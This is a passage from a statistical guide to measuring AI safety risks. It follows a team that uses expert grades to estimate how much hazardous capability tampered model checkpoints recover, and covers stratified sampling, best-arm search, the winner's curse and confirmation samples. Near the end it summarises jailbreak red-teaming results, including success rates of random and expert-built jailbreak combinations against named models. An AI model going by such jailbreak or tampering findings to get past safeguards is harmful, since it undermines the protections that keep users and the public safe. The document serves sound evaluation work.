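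That guarantee is less useful to a team that already has strata. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to AttributedQA and found lower error than with equal probabilities for 18 of the 19 systems. But it outperformed the ten-bin stratified mean for only four, while a capped version of the original active method did so for seven. Zrnic and Candès report that active inference can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need, but the classical methods they compared it with don't use automatic scores.

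The number of grades can also exceed the budget. If independent draws produce 600 grades on average, the total would typically be about 24 above or below that. The robust method exceeded its planned number of labels in about 48% of the AttributedQA runs. Fixed quotas within strata are easier to schedule and, on this evidence, usually at least as accurate.

### When a paid pilot is worthwhile

The team first uses some expert grades in a pilot to estimate how much verdicts vary within each stratum, then sets quotas for the remaining grades. Liu and colleagues used about a fifth of the budget on the pilot, with at least two labels per stratum.

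A small pilot can easily give a misleading estimate of a stratum's standard deviation. If only 2% of the answers in a stratum are usable, a pilot that grades seven of them will find no usable answers 87% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and a strict Neyman rule would assign no more grades to that stratum. Liu and colleagues moderated the estimates by taking their square roots, and they used proportional quotas if any estimate was zero. In one preference test, at least one estimate was zero every time, so the pilot never changed the quotas.

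Pooling the pilot grades with the later ones makes the estimate for the low-scoring stratum too low on average. If the pilot happens to find no usable answers there, the team adds few grades, and the unluckily low result remains. If the pilot finds several, the team adds many more grades, which dilute the luckily high result. In the AttributedQA tests, this bias was as large as 1.83 percentage points.

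With the learned quotas, unbiased ways of combining the two rounds rarely gained enough to make up for the grading used in the pilot. One never did better than simple proportional sampling on any of the 19 systems, and another did better on only one. Pooling the rounds did better on 14, despite its bias. However, quotas set from judge scores alone, after the same proportional first round, had lower error than the learned quotas on all 19.

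The pilot did improve the estimates when Liu and colleagues averaged the learned quotas with the judge-based ones. Compared with judge-based quotas alone, error fell for 17 of the 19 systems, and the median reduction was 7.4%. In the preference tests, the same approach helped in only one of eight cases. A pilot could not have helped much there, because even ideal quotas would have reduced squared error by only 1% to 11% compared with proportional sampling. For the AttributedQA systems, the possible reduction was 8% to 69%.

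In the running example, ideal quotas would reduce squared error by 29%, so better information about the strata could be worth having. The team can get some of it from the 60 grades it already planned to use to check the judge. If it drew those answers at random within each attack type, about six should come from the high-scoring stratum. Six grades are too few to estimate a standard deviation, but they are enough to reveal extreme overconfidence. If the true usable share is 60%, there is a 95% chance that experts will reject at least one of the six. The team could then use proportional quotas instead. Leaving these 60 grades out of the final mean avoids the bias from reusing them and increases the standard error by only about 5%.

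### Confidence intervals and the number of strata

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With Neyman quotas, the interval in the running example would be about 11.5% to 15.3% for the usable share, or 0.16 to 0.26 for recovery. This assumes that the team fixes the quotas in advance and can estimate the standard error well.

Intervals after a pilot can be much too narrow. Liu and colleagues counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean for the 19 AttributedQA systems, using pooled labels:

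| Quotas after the proportional first round | Intervals containing the true mean |
|---|---|
| From judge scores alone | 93.75% to 95.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 75.24% to 91.22% |
| Average of learned and judge-based | 88.09% to 93.54% |

The averaged quotas gave the most accurate estimates in most cases, but their intervals were too narrow. A team that must report whether average recovery is below a limit should therefore prefer fixed quotas, even if the estimates are somewhat less precise.

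With learned quotas and an unbiased estimate, the intervals' coverage was still only 84.97% to 92.99%. The variance estimates were correct on average because a few very large ones offset many small ones, but their median was only 55% to 75% of the true variance. When Liu and colleagues used the true variance instead, coverage rose to about 94% or 95%.

Very small strata cause the same problem even with fixed quotas. If the team divided each of its six attack types into ten score bins, it would have 60 strata with ten grades each. If only 2% of a stratum's answers were usable, its ten graded answers would include no usable ones 82% of the time, and its estimated variance would then be zero. In one AttributedQA test with 100 labels and judge-based quotas, nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only 85.53% of the time.

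Using fewer strata can also make the estimate itself more accurate. HelpSteer3 has four task groups, so ten bins per group produced 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of these strata received only two each, and five bins per group gave a lower squared error than ten with one of the judges. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bins as a starting point and fewer for small budgets. If our team used three score bands within each attack type, and the types had similar mixes of scores, proportional quotas would put between 10 and 70 grades in each stratum.

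### Comparing averages

When a team compares two safeguards or attack types, the important error is the one in the difference between the two estimates:

Var(p̂_A − p̂_B) = Var(p̂_A) + Var(p̂_B) − 2 × Cov(p̂_A, p̂_B)

A sampling method can reduce error in most of the separate averages and still make the comparison between systems less reliable. With 250 labels per AttributedQA system, judge-based quotas reduced error for 13 of the 19 systems, but they led to the right choice of best system in 97.21% of trials, against 99.07% for proportional quotas. With 100 labels per system, judge-based quotas led to the wrong choice in 14.21% of trials, against 10.10% for proportional quotas.

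This is mostly because the best system was one of the two that reranked with AutoAIS. Judge-based quotas raised the squared error of its estimate by 51%, while slightly lowering the error for its two closest competitors. Better estimates for most of the other systems didn't make up for the much worse estimate of the best one.

Using the same questions for both sides of a comparison helps, because an unusually easy or hard selection then shifts both estimates in the same direction. In the AttributedQA tests, Liu and colleagues put the questions in one random order for every system and took the first ones that fitted each stratum. With proportional quotas and 250 labels per system, this reduced the share of pairs of systems ranked in the wrong order from 7.8% to 6.7%. A team comparing two safeguards can do the same at no extra cost. Proportional quotas are the safer choice unless earlier expert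 grades show that the judge is equally reliable for both safeguards.

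## Searching for the attack that recovers most

Grading a few answers from every checkpoint estimates the average well but reveals very little about any one checkpoint. With an even spread of 2.5 grades per checkpoint, the standard error is sqrt(0.3 × 0.7 / 2.5), or 29 percentage points, for a checkpoint with a usable share of 30%, and 31 points for one at 60%. The measured difference between the two then has a standard error of 42 points, which is larger than the true difference of 30. Reducing the standard error at 30% to 5 points would take 84 grades per checkpoint, or 20,160 in all. To find the worst case, the team has to drop weak checkpoints early and use the saved grades on the strong ones.

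### Finding the best option from few samples

Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each machine pays out at an unknown average rate, and a player has a limited number of pulls to find the one that pays best. Here each checkpoint is an arm, each expert grade is a pull, and the usable share is the average payout, so the best arm is the most dangerous checkpoint.

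The problem has two versions. With fixed confidence, the searcher sets an acceptable chance of error and keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough. With a fixed budget, which is our team's situation, the searcher has a set number of samples and tries to make an error as unlikely as possible. According to *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), the fixed-budget version appears to be significantly harder unless the searcher knows beforehand how difficult the problem is, which depends mainly on how close the other options are to the best one. But Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, found that the fixed-budget version may be easier when only two options remain.

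Suppose screening has produced a shortlist of 24 checkpoints, and the team reserves 240 of its 600 grades for the search.

### Sequential halving

Karnin and colleagues (2013) proposed sequential halving for the fixed-budget version, and *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes it as near-optimal when the options' results are equally variable. The method divides the budget equally among the rounds. In each round, experts grade the same number of answers from every remaining checkpoint, and the team then drops the half with the lowest results. With 24 checkpoints, this takes five rounds of 48 grades:

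| Round | Checkpoints | New grades on each | Total grades on each | Standard error at a usable share of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 35 points |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 20 points |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 13 points |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 30 | 9 points |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | 54 | 7 points |

After the fifth round, the team picks the checkpoint with the higher usable share. The team should rank checkpoints on all their grades so far, not only those from the latest round, because the earlier grades are still evidence.

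Suppose one checkpoint has a usable share of 60% and all the others are at 30%. Grading each of the 240 checkpoints twice would take 480 grades and identify the strongest less than 2% of the time, because too many others would match its score by luck. If the strongest is among the 24 on the shortlist, grading each of those ten times would identify it about half the time, while sequential halving with the same total of 240 grades would identify it roughly 70% of the time.

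Karnin and colleagues proved that the chance of missing the best option is at most:

3 × log2(K) × exp(−T / (8 × H × log2(K)))

Here K is the number of options, T is the number of samples, and H measures the difficulty of the problem. With the options ranked from best to worst, H is the largest value, from rank 2 onwards, of an option's rank divided by the square of its gap to the best. In the example, H is 24 / 0.3², or about 267. With 240 grades the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a 90% chance of success would take about 48,000 grades.

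The formula is far too pessimistic for planning, but it shows how the required budget grows. Halving all the gaps quadruples that budget, and adding checkpoints close to the best one also increases it. Other methods cannot avoid this growth entirely. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) cites a proof by Carpentier and Locatelli that the chance of error cannot in general fall faster than about exp(−T / (H × log K)), where H is a similar measure of difficulty.

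Sequential halving can be extended to handle options with unequal variances, but this would make little difference here. The variance of a yes-or-no grade is 0.21 at a usable share of 30% and 0.24 at 60%, so giving each option the same number of grades within a round is good enough.

The usable shares that the search produces are poor estimates for the checkpoints it drops. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves that under sequential halving they are too low on average. As with pooled pilot grades, a bad start stays in the record while later grades dilute a lucky one. The team should not report a dropped checkpoint's result as its recovery. (The winner's result has its own bias, usually upwards, which the confirmation sample has to correct.)

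### What the first round can lose

Two grades are very little evidence for dropping a checkpoint. In the example, the strongest checkpoint has a true share of 60%, so it scores zero out of two with a probability of 0.4², or 16%. A zero almost always eliminates it, because about 12 of the 23 weaker checkpoints will have at least one usable answer. It can also score one out of two and lose a tie for the last places. Altogether, the first round drops it about 20% of the time.

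The team could use judge scores to break ties, or give each checkpoint more grades in the first round:

| First round | Chance of dropping the strongest checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Two grades each, ties broken at random | 20% |
| Two grades each, and the judge ranks it first in every tie | 9% |
| Two grades each, and the judge ranks it last in every tie | 42% |
| Four grades each, ties broken at random | 13% |

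Breaking ties with the judge is risky because it can more than double the loss. Checkpoint B from the screening example wrote short, cautious answers that the judge underrated, so it would probably lose most of its ties. The team should break ties this way only if its earlier check of the judge found no large bias between attack types. Even then, the judge could underrate B if B is unusual for its type.

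It is safer to use the judge only to compare answers from the same checkpoint, through the correction used for average recovery. If the two graded answers have lower judge scores than the checkpoint's other 98, the correction raises the estimate. Any judge bias shared by all 100 answers cancels. If judge scores and expert grades had a correlation of 0.6 within a checkpoint, two grades with the correction would give an estimate about as precise as three grades without it.

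A larger first round doesn't depend on the judge. It would use 96 grades, four on each of the 24 checkpoints. The team could then divide 48 grades among the best 12, 48 among the best six and 48 among the best three, and choose the winner from those three. Each finalist would have 32 grades instead of 54, but the overall chance of finding the strongest checkpoint would rise to roughly 75%.

Early mistakes also tend to cause larger errors than late ones. If the team drops a checkpoint at 60% in the first round and finishes with one at 30%, it understates the worst-case recovery by 0.75. Choosing a finalist at 55% over one at 60% understates it by only 0.125.

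### Dividing grades by ratio

Sequential halving gives every remaining checkpoint the same number of grades, even if some are clearly ahead. Chen, Lin, Yücesan and Chick (2000) developed a more flexible method, optimal computing budget allocation, for choosing among simulated designs. It sets the number of samples for each option according to how far it is behind the leader and how much its results vary. For every option i other than the leader b:

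n_i is proportional to (S_i / Δ_i)²

and for the leader:

n_b = S_b × sqrt(Σ n_i² / S_i²)

S_i is the standard deviation of an option's grades, Δ_i is its gap to the leader, and the sum covers every option except the leader. Suppose four checkpoints remain and the team has 48 grades for the next batch:

| Estimated usable share | Gap to the leader | Grades in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 21 |
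| 50% | 10 points | 21 |
| 40% | 20 points | 5 |
| 20% | 40 points | 1 |

Nearly all the grades go to the two checkpoints that the team could most easily confuse. The ratios describe total grades, so the team would subtract those each checkpoint already has. The table's figures hold if the earlier grades are few enough to ignore.

The rule is unreliable after only a few grades because it treats the estimates as exact. A checkpoint that has scored zero out of two has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so it would get no more grades. Adding one imaginary usable answer and one imaginary unusable answer to every checkpoint's record prevents this. A checkpoint tied with the leader has a gap of zero, so it would get the whole batch. Treating any gap below, say, five points as five points fixes that problem, and it is a sensible minimum because it hardly matters which of two almost equally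 dangerous checkpoints the team reports as the worst.

### Comparing a leader with a challenger

Other methods, such as LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds), put a confidence interval around each option's estimate. At each step, LUCB samples the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the challenger, which has the highest upper bound among the other options. The challenger may have scored well so far, or it may have too few grades for the team to rule it out. The search stops when the leader's lower bound is above every other option's upper bound.

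LUCB is a fixed-confidence method, so it may not finish within the team's 240 grades. It can look for several top options at once, which could help a team that wants to send the two or three strongest checkpoints for confirmation. *Nonlinear Sequential Accepts and Rejects for Identification of Top Arms* (Shahrampour and Tarokh, 2017) describes LUCB as an improvement on an earlier method for finding several top options.

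The best method depends partly on how the experts work. At 15 minutes per grade, a round of 48 takes 12 hours of expert time, or two hours each for six people. Sequential halving suits a panel that grades in rounds because the team knows the size of every round in advance and can mix the answers before handing them out. The ratio rule also works in batches, but it needs reasonable estimates first. The original form of LUCB picks the next two options after every step, so most of the panel would sit idle while one or two people graded.

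A sensible plan would be to use halving until about six checkpoints remain, each with at least ten grades, and then divide the later batches by ratio. After each batch, the team can calculate confidence bounds to check whether any discarded checkpoint could still be the strongest. The bounds will almost never rule out a checkpoint discarded after only two grades.

### Combining the search with a judge

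*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar search in customer service, where a company wants to choose the best of several chatbots or support systems. A language model scores every case cheaply, and people can audit some of the cases at a higher cost.

They proved that judge scores alone can fail, however many there are, if the judge's bias differs between options. Ao and colleagues give a simple example in a later version of the paper. A judge gives each of two options a score of 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, but the true results behind those scores differ:

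| | True result when the judge gives 0 | True result when the judge gives 1 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the two rows were swapped, Option 2 would be better, but the judge's scores would not change. Any method that uses only those scores must therefore choose the wrong option at least half the time in one of the two situations.

Ao and colleagues proved that if a team chooses which cases to audit by judge score and then takes a plain average, that average can converge to the wrong value however many cases the team audits. Unequal quotas distort an average in the same way when it lacks stratum weights. To avoid the error, they apply Zrnic and Candès's estimator to each option separately. The estimator weights each audited case by the inverse of its probability of being audited, so the team must record each case's probability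 when it decides whether to audit it.

Their search algorithm, PP-LUCB, puts a confidence interval around this corrected estimate. In each step it does the following:

- It picks a leader and a challenger, as LUCB does.
- It draws a new case for each of them and gets the judge's score.
- It audits the case with a probability that is higher where the judge's past errors have been larger, but never below a set minimum.
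- It updates the estimates and stops if the leader's interval is above all the others.

The intervals remain valid however often the algorithm checks them. If audits arrive late, the intervals widen to allow for the missing results. Ao and colleagues tested delays in 60 runs, with a median delay of at most three steps, and the algorithm chose the right option every time. However, the test compared only two models, with accuracies of about 100% and 7%.

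### How strong the results are

The main tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 4 | Targeted audits cost 48% to 50% less than uniform ones |
| Support tickets | 3 | Correct choice in 40 of 40 runs |
| Support tickets with different queueing rules | 6 | One of the two best options chosen in 75% of runs with about 6% of cases audited, and in 85% with about 50% audited |
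| MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations | 6 | Correct choice in 32% of 40 runs |

In the simulation, uniform auditing typically checked 10% of cases. When the best option led by 0.10, average effort fell from 1,552 to 809 units, counting a judge call as one unit and an audit as 20. But the simulated judge had the same underlying bias for every option, which is easier than the situation in which judge scores alone fail. In another simulation, the variance of the judge's errors was five times as high for one kind of case as for another. Targeting audits reduced effort by 21.2% when the algorithm was given the variances in advance, but by only 7.8% when it had to estimate them.

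The support-ticket result is less impressive than it looks, because people were hardly needed to find the winner. The three set-ups classified tickets about equally well, with an accuracy score of around 0.85. Their final scores differed (0.85, 0.68 and 0.28) because Ao and colleagues subtracted a penalty for long responses, and a computer can measure length exactly. The paper also reports a 90% reduction in audit cost for this test, which is what auditing 10% of the cases would produce.

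The formal guarantee probably does not apply to the results of those 40 runs. Each run had at most 200 evaluations, and with a minimum audit probability of 10% or less, the paper's formula would give intervals extending more than 3 units either way on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs must have used tighter intervals or returned the current leader when they reached the limit. The later version reports a four-option experiment in which none of 1,000 PP-LUCB runs had stopped after 2,000 steps.

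MT-Bench is probably closer to hazard grading, since the answers are free text and the best options are close together. Random guessing among six options would be right 17% of the time, so 32% is better than chance but too low to base a release decision on.

### Applying it to hazard grading

The proof about biased judges applies to tampering tests because the judge's bias is likely to differ between attack types. The corrected estimator also applies if experts' grades are a fair standard. Ao and colleagues treat human audits as the truth and leave disagreement between reviewers to future work. One strict grader could cause our team to eliminate a dangerous checkpoint, which is another reason to give every grader a similar mix of checkpoints in each round.

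Grading an answer that was unlikely to be selected can change the corrected estimate sharply, as it can for the average, and the change is larger with only 100 judge scores per checkpoint. If an expert rejects one answer that had a 10% chance of selection and a judge score of 0.9, the estimate falls by nine percentage points. With only a few grades on each checkpoint, choosing answers at random within score strata is safer than using very unequal probabilities.

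A guarantee with 95% confidence would require far too many expert grades. With expert grades alone and the type of interval Ao and colleagues use, the team would need about 230 grades on each of two finalists to separate usable shares of 60% and 30%. That is about 460 grades, with none spent on the other 22 checkpoints. The team can realistically aim for a good chance of finding a checkpoint near the top, but it cannot prove that it has found the top one.

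The later version describes another way to save human work: using one human label to score several options. In BANKING77, a set of customers' banking questions, each question has one correct category. Four set-ups answered 385 questions and disagreed on only 47, so labels for the other 338 could not affect the comparison. Uniform sampling needed an average of 222 labels to find a set-up within one percentage point of the best, while sampling only the disagreements needed an average of 28. Hazard grading can't save nearly as much this way, because two checkpoints will rarely write the same procedure and an expert has to read each one. Still, an expert who has just studied the rubric for one question could probably grade several checkpoints' answers to it faster than answers to unrelated questions. Giving all the remaining checkpoints the same questions in a round also makes the comparison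 fairer.

### Finding every checkpoint above a threshold

A team may care more about how many checkpoints are dangerous than about which is the worst. In that case, the grades should go to checkpoints near the danger threshold, because those are the uncertain cases. A checkpoint clearly below the threshold needs no more grades, and neither does one clearly above it, even if it might be the worst of all.

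*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how many prompts make a model behave in a given way more often than a set threshold. The same calculation works for counting dangerous checkpoints. It starts with a prior distribution for each checkpoint's true share of usable answers and updates it after every grade. If the prior treats all shares from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after r usable answers out of n, the share has a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution, which gives the probability that it is above the threshold. Adding these probabilities across checkpoints gives the expected number of dangerous ones.

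The next grade goes to the checkpoint where it should reduce the variance of that number most. With a danger threshold of 25%, three checkpoints with ten grades each would compare as follows:

| Usable answers out of 10 | Probability of being above the threshold | Expected reduction in variance from one more grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 46% | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.0004 |

The expected number above the threshold is about 1.5. The next grade should go to the checkpoint with two usable answers, whereas a search for the worst case would concentrate on the one with five.

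Kher and colleagues compared this rule with sampling every prompt equally often. The rule reached the same accuracy with 40% fewer samples on GAIA (27 questions that require web searches), 47% fewer on ALFWorld (15 simulated household tasks) and 48% fewer on MT-Bench. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it saved no samples at the main threshold, a 95% chance of refusal. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, so most of them were equally hard to place above or below the threshold. At thresholds of 80% or less, the rule needed 54% to 84% fewer samples. A tampering team should likewise expect little benefit if most checkpoints are close to its danger threshold.

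The size of the advantage also depends on how error is measured. Kher and colleagues measured it against the estimate their own model would give after seeing all the stored data. With an average of ten samples per question on GAIA, equal sampling had 3.4 times the error of the adaptive rule. When they instead measured error against a plain count of the questions whose observed success rate was above the threshold, the ratio was only 1.1. They note that the plain count is itself noisy, with only 20 stored samples per question.

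The method can also produce wrong, overconfident estimates if its statistical model is unsuitable. Kher and colleagues tested this with two language models acting as judges, each of which rated 100 responses from 1 to 5. The method estimated how many responses each judge would give a 5 more than 75% of the time. One version allowed any pattern of ratings. Its 90% intervals contained the true number in 98% to 100% of runs, and it needed 81% to 88% fewer samples than equal sampling. Another version assumed that a judge's ratings of a response cluster around a single value. Its 90% intervals contained the true number in only 13% to 23% of runs for one judge, Gemma-4-31B, which often gave the same response either a very high or a very low rating.

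Adaptive sampling made the problem worse because it gave the most samples to the responses with split ratings, which looked the most uncertain. The extra samples narrowed the intervals without correcting the false assumption. The researchers knew the true answer in this test because they had simulated the ratings from the judges' own probabilities.

Yes-or-no grades with a separate distribution for each checkpoint avoid that assumption. But a team with few grades may pool information by assuming that the 40 runs of an attack type cluster around a common value. Tampering results don't always cluster. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, found a sudden jump after changing one hyperparameter. If most runs of a type fail and a few succeed, a pooled model will pull the estimates for the successful runs down towards the failures, and an adaptive search may then stop grading the checkpoints that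 matter most. Setting aside a few grades for randomly chosen checkpoints, whatever the model predicts, gives the team a chance to notice this error.

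## Confirming and reporting the worst case

The search ends with a leading checkpoint and an estimate of its usable share. Grading noise inflates that estimate because the checkpoint was chosen for its high score, but a limited search misses stronger attacks, which makes the estimate too low as a measure of the worst case.

### How far the winner's estimate is off

Suppose all 24 checkpoints on the shortlist have a true usable share of 30%, and experts grade ten answers from each. Each checkpoint has a 4.73% chance of producing six or more usable answers. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.0473)^24, or 69%. The highest observed share averages 59%, so the team would report a recovery of about 1.36, although every checkpoint's true recovery is 0.625.

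Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in experiments where a language model wrote four new versions of an instruction at a time. The version that scored best on a small test set scored lower on held-out questions than on that set. Across nine settings and test sets of 8 to 256 items, the drop was about as large as expected from the noise in the scores.

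The winner's curse is much weaker when one option is far ahead. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) re-examined JOBSTART, a job-training experiment at 13 American sites. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500, while the others showed little effect. A later study copied the San Jose programme at 12 new sites and found an effect of −$1,135. The curse explains almost none of this drop. Although the best site's estimate was typically almost $2,000 too high in simulations based on the 13 results, San Jose's lead was so large that correcting its actual estimate changed it by no more than $3.

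### Why the two errors don't cancel

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the error in the chosen option's estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. Adding a term for attacks that nobody tested gives:

reported share − highest share an attacker could reach = inflation − missed checkpoint − missed attacks

Inflation is the reported share minus the chosen checkpoint's true share. The missed checkpoint term is the gap between the chosen checkpoint and the worst one tested, and the missed attacks term is the gap between the worst one tested and the attacker's best. If inflation is 14 points and the two missed terms are 5 and 20 points, the reported share is 11 points too low (5 + 20 − 14).

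More grades per checkpoint reduce inflation but not the error from missed attacks. With 50 grades on each of the 24 identical checkpoints, the average top reading would fall from 59% to about 43%. More runs reduce the error from missed attacks but increase inflation, because each added checkpoint is another chance for a high reading by luck. With ten grades on each of 240 identical checkpoints, the average top reading would be 73%.

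The team cannot tell from its grades which error is larger, because the same grades could lead it to report 59% whether an attacker could reach only 35% or as much as 70%. The report would be 24 points too high in the first case and 11 points too low in the second.

### New grades for the chosen checkpoint

The simplest remedy for inflation is a confirmation sample. The team chooses one checkpoint, ends the search, and has experts grade new answers from it. The team calculates the reported share from these new grades alone. They had no influence on the choice, so their plain average is an unbiased estimate for that checkpoint.

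With 60 new grades and a usable share of 45%, the standard error is sqrt(0.45 × 0.55 / 60), or 6.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 32% to 58%. In the running example, a 45% share corresponds to a recovery of 1.0, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.31.

The search may already have used 54 of the checkpoint's 100 answers, leaving too few for a confirmation sample of 60. The team should therefore have the checkpoint answer all the questions again, which takes little compute, and can draw the sample at random from the new answers. Graders should receive the sample mixed with answers from other checkpoints, as in the search.

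Grades set aside for confirmation can't be used in the search. In simulations by Andrews and colleagues, using half the JOBSTART data to choose a site and half to evaluate it lowered the chosen site's true effect by over 25% on average. Setting aside 60 of 300 grades should do less harm.

Dividing the 60 grades among three finalists would give each an interval of about ±22 points. If the team then reported only the highest result, that result would again be inflated. For example, if all three had a true rate of 45%, the highest measured rate would average about 54%. The team should choose one finalist beforehand or report all three.

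Even a perfect confirmation sample estimates only the chosen checkpoint's recovery, and that checkpoint may not be the worst one tested. But the worst case is at least as high as the chosen checkpoint's recovery, so a lower limit for the chosen checkpoint also applies to the worst case. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower limit is a usable share of 34%, or a recovery of 0.74. The team can claim that the worst case is at least this high, however poor its search was.

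### Choosing the size of the confirmation sample

A power calculation shows how many grades the team needs to distinguish a dangerous checkpoint from one exactly at the danger threshold. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, give an example from tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. Their formula for the number of trials is:

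n = [(z_α × sqrt(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β × sqrt(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

Here p0 is the threshold and p1 is the higher rate the test should detect. z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm at the threshold, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection. With p0 = 0.75 and p1 = 0.85, the formula gives 102.6, so the test needs 103 trials to detect a ten-point difference.

(The leaderboard itself used a looser test. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on 75% of 72 requests, including those already used for screening, so some borderline ones may have passed by luck.)

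For our team's threshold, a usable share of 25%, the formula gives:

| True usable share | Recovery | New grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.625 | 483 |
| 35% | 0.75 | 125 |
| 40% | 0.875 | 57 |
| 45% | 1.0 | 32 |

Sixty grades are enough if the checkpoint is well above the threshold, but a checkpoint close to it would need more grades than the team can afford. A test with the usual error rates is also poorly suited to a release decision, because it would miss a checkpoint at 40% one time in five. If the team accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm at the threshold, it needs 61 grades, four more than before, for a 95% chance of detecting that checkpoint.

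### Corrections without new grades

A team that has run out of grades can adjust the search results instead. Simultaneous bounds widen the intervals for all 24 checkpoints until they are correct together with 95% confidence, so the confidence level holds whichever checkpoint the team picks. For independent, roughly normal estimates, each interval extends 3.07 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. The normal approximation is poor with ten grades per checkpoint, and an exact interval for a checkpoint with six usable answers out of ten runs from about 14% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that some earlier methods of this kind give equally wide intervals even when the winner is obvious. Its own method concentrates precision on the winner and can still give useful intervals for close competitors.

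If every checkpoint has a fixed number of grades, the team can get an upper limit for the worst one by calculating an ordinary one-sided 95% limit for each and reporting the highest. This limit needs no widening, because the truly worst checkpoint's own limit will be high enough 95% of the time, and the highest limit can't be lower. However, the limits are high when there are few grades. Six usable answers out of ten give a limit of 85%, and even none out of two gives 78%.

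Andrews and colleagues also developed a conditional correction. It treats the winner's estimate as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the runner-up's estimate, since a lower draw would not have won. The corrected estimate is the true value for which half of such draws would be above the observed result. Suppose the leader has a usable share of 50% after 50 grades:

| Lead over the runner-up | Corrected usable share |
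|---|---|
| 20 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 49% |
| 5 points | 46% |
| 2 points | 34% |

The conditional correction leaves a clear winner's estimate unchanged, but a narrow lead is weak evidence of a high share. The conditional intervals can also be very wide. In a second application, to American neighbourhoods chosen for economic mobility, they averaged 21.46 percentile points wide, against 1.13 for conventional intervals. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid that combines the conditional correction with simultaneous bounds. Its intervals averaged 3.58 points wide, but its guarantee holds only on average over the winners that might have been chosen, not for each particular winner.

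*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter intervals than existing methods if the selection includes carefully chosen randomness. A team would have to plan for that randomness before picking the winner. The simple truncated-normal formula doesn't fit sequential halving, where earlier results determine how many grades each checkpoint receives.

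Shrinkage moves each estimate towards the shortlist's mean:

shrunken share = mean + B × (estimate − mean)

B is the variance of the true shares divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance. If all 24 checkpoints have a true share of 30%, B is close to 0 and shrinkage correctly removes nearly all the inflation. But if one is at 60% and the others are at 30%, B is about 0.15 with ten grades each, and a correct reading of 60% shrinks to about 35%. The reported recovery would then be 0.75 instead of 1.375, so shrinkage would hide the checkpoint the team was looking for.

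Estimating the spread from the data doesn't solve this if the true values are not normally distributed. In simulations of the neighbourhood data, nominal 95% intervals from such a method contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area. Tampering results can jump after a small change in settings, so shrinkage is a poor choice for reporting the worst case.

No correction is best for every purpose. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate did best when options differed greatly, while cross-fitting, which chooses an option with one part of the data and estimates its value with another, did best when they were similar. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correction reduced the inflation in winning benchmark scores, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank. Our team should pay for a confirmation sample if it can, because its validity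 doesn't depend on how the search worked.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

None of these corrections helps with attacks the team didn't try. If a share s of all possible runs would reach the danger threshold, the chance that n runs all stay below it is (1 − s)^n. When no run has reached the threshold, setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on s of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

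For 40 harmless runs of one attack type, the exact limit is 7.2%. An attacker who tried ten random settings could still have up to a 53% chance of success. For 240 harmless runs spread equally over the six types, the limit is 1.2% and the same attacker's chance is at most 12%. These limits assume that the settings were random and that the team would have recognised a dangerous checkpoint. If experts graded only the 24 on the shortlist, the evidence that the other 216 are harmless comes mainly from the judge.

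The limits say nothing about an attacker who chooses settings well. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. The combinations counted as successes if they were universal in at least one of five subject areas:

| Model | Random combinations | Expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
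| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. These ratios won't carry over to tampering, because they come from prompting closed models and using automatic graders to score the results. But they show that a skilled attacker may succeed much more often than random trials do. For the two models with no successes, Timm and colleagues report that finding a universal jailbreak with their method would cost more than $14,200 in each subject area. They state that this result does not guarantee security, and they did not test attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

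### How the maximum grows with more runs

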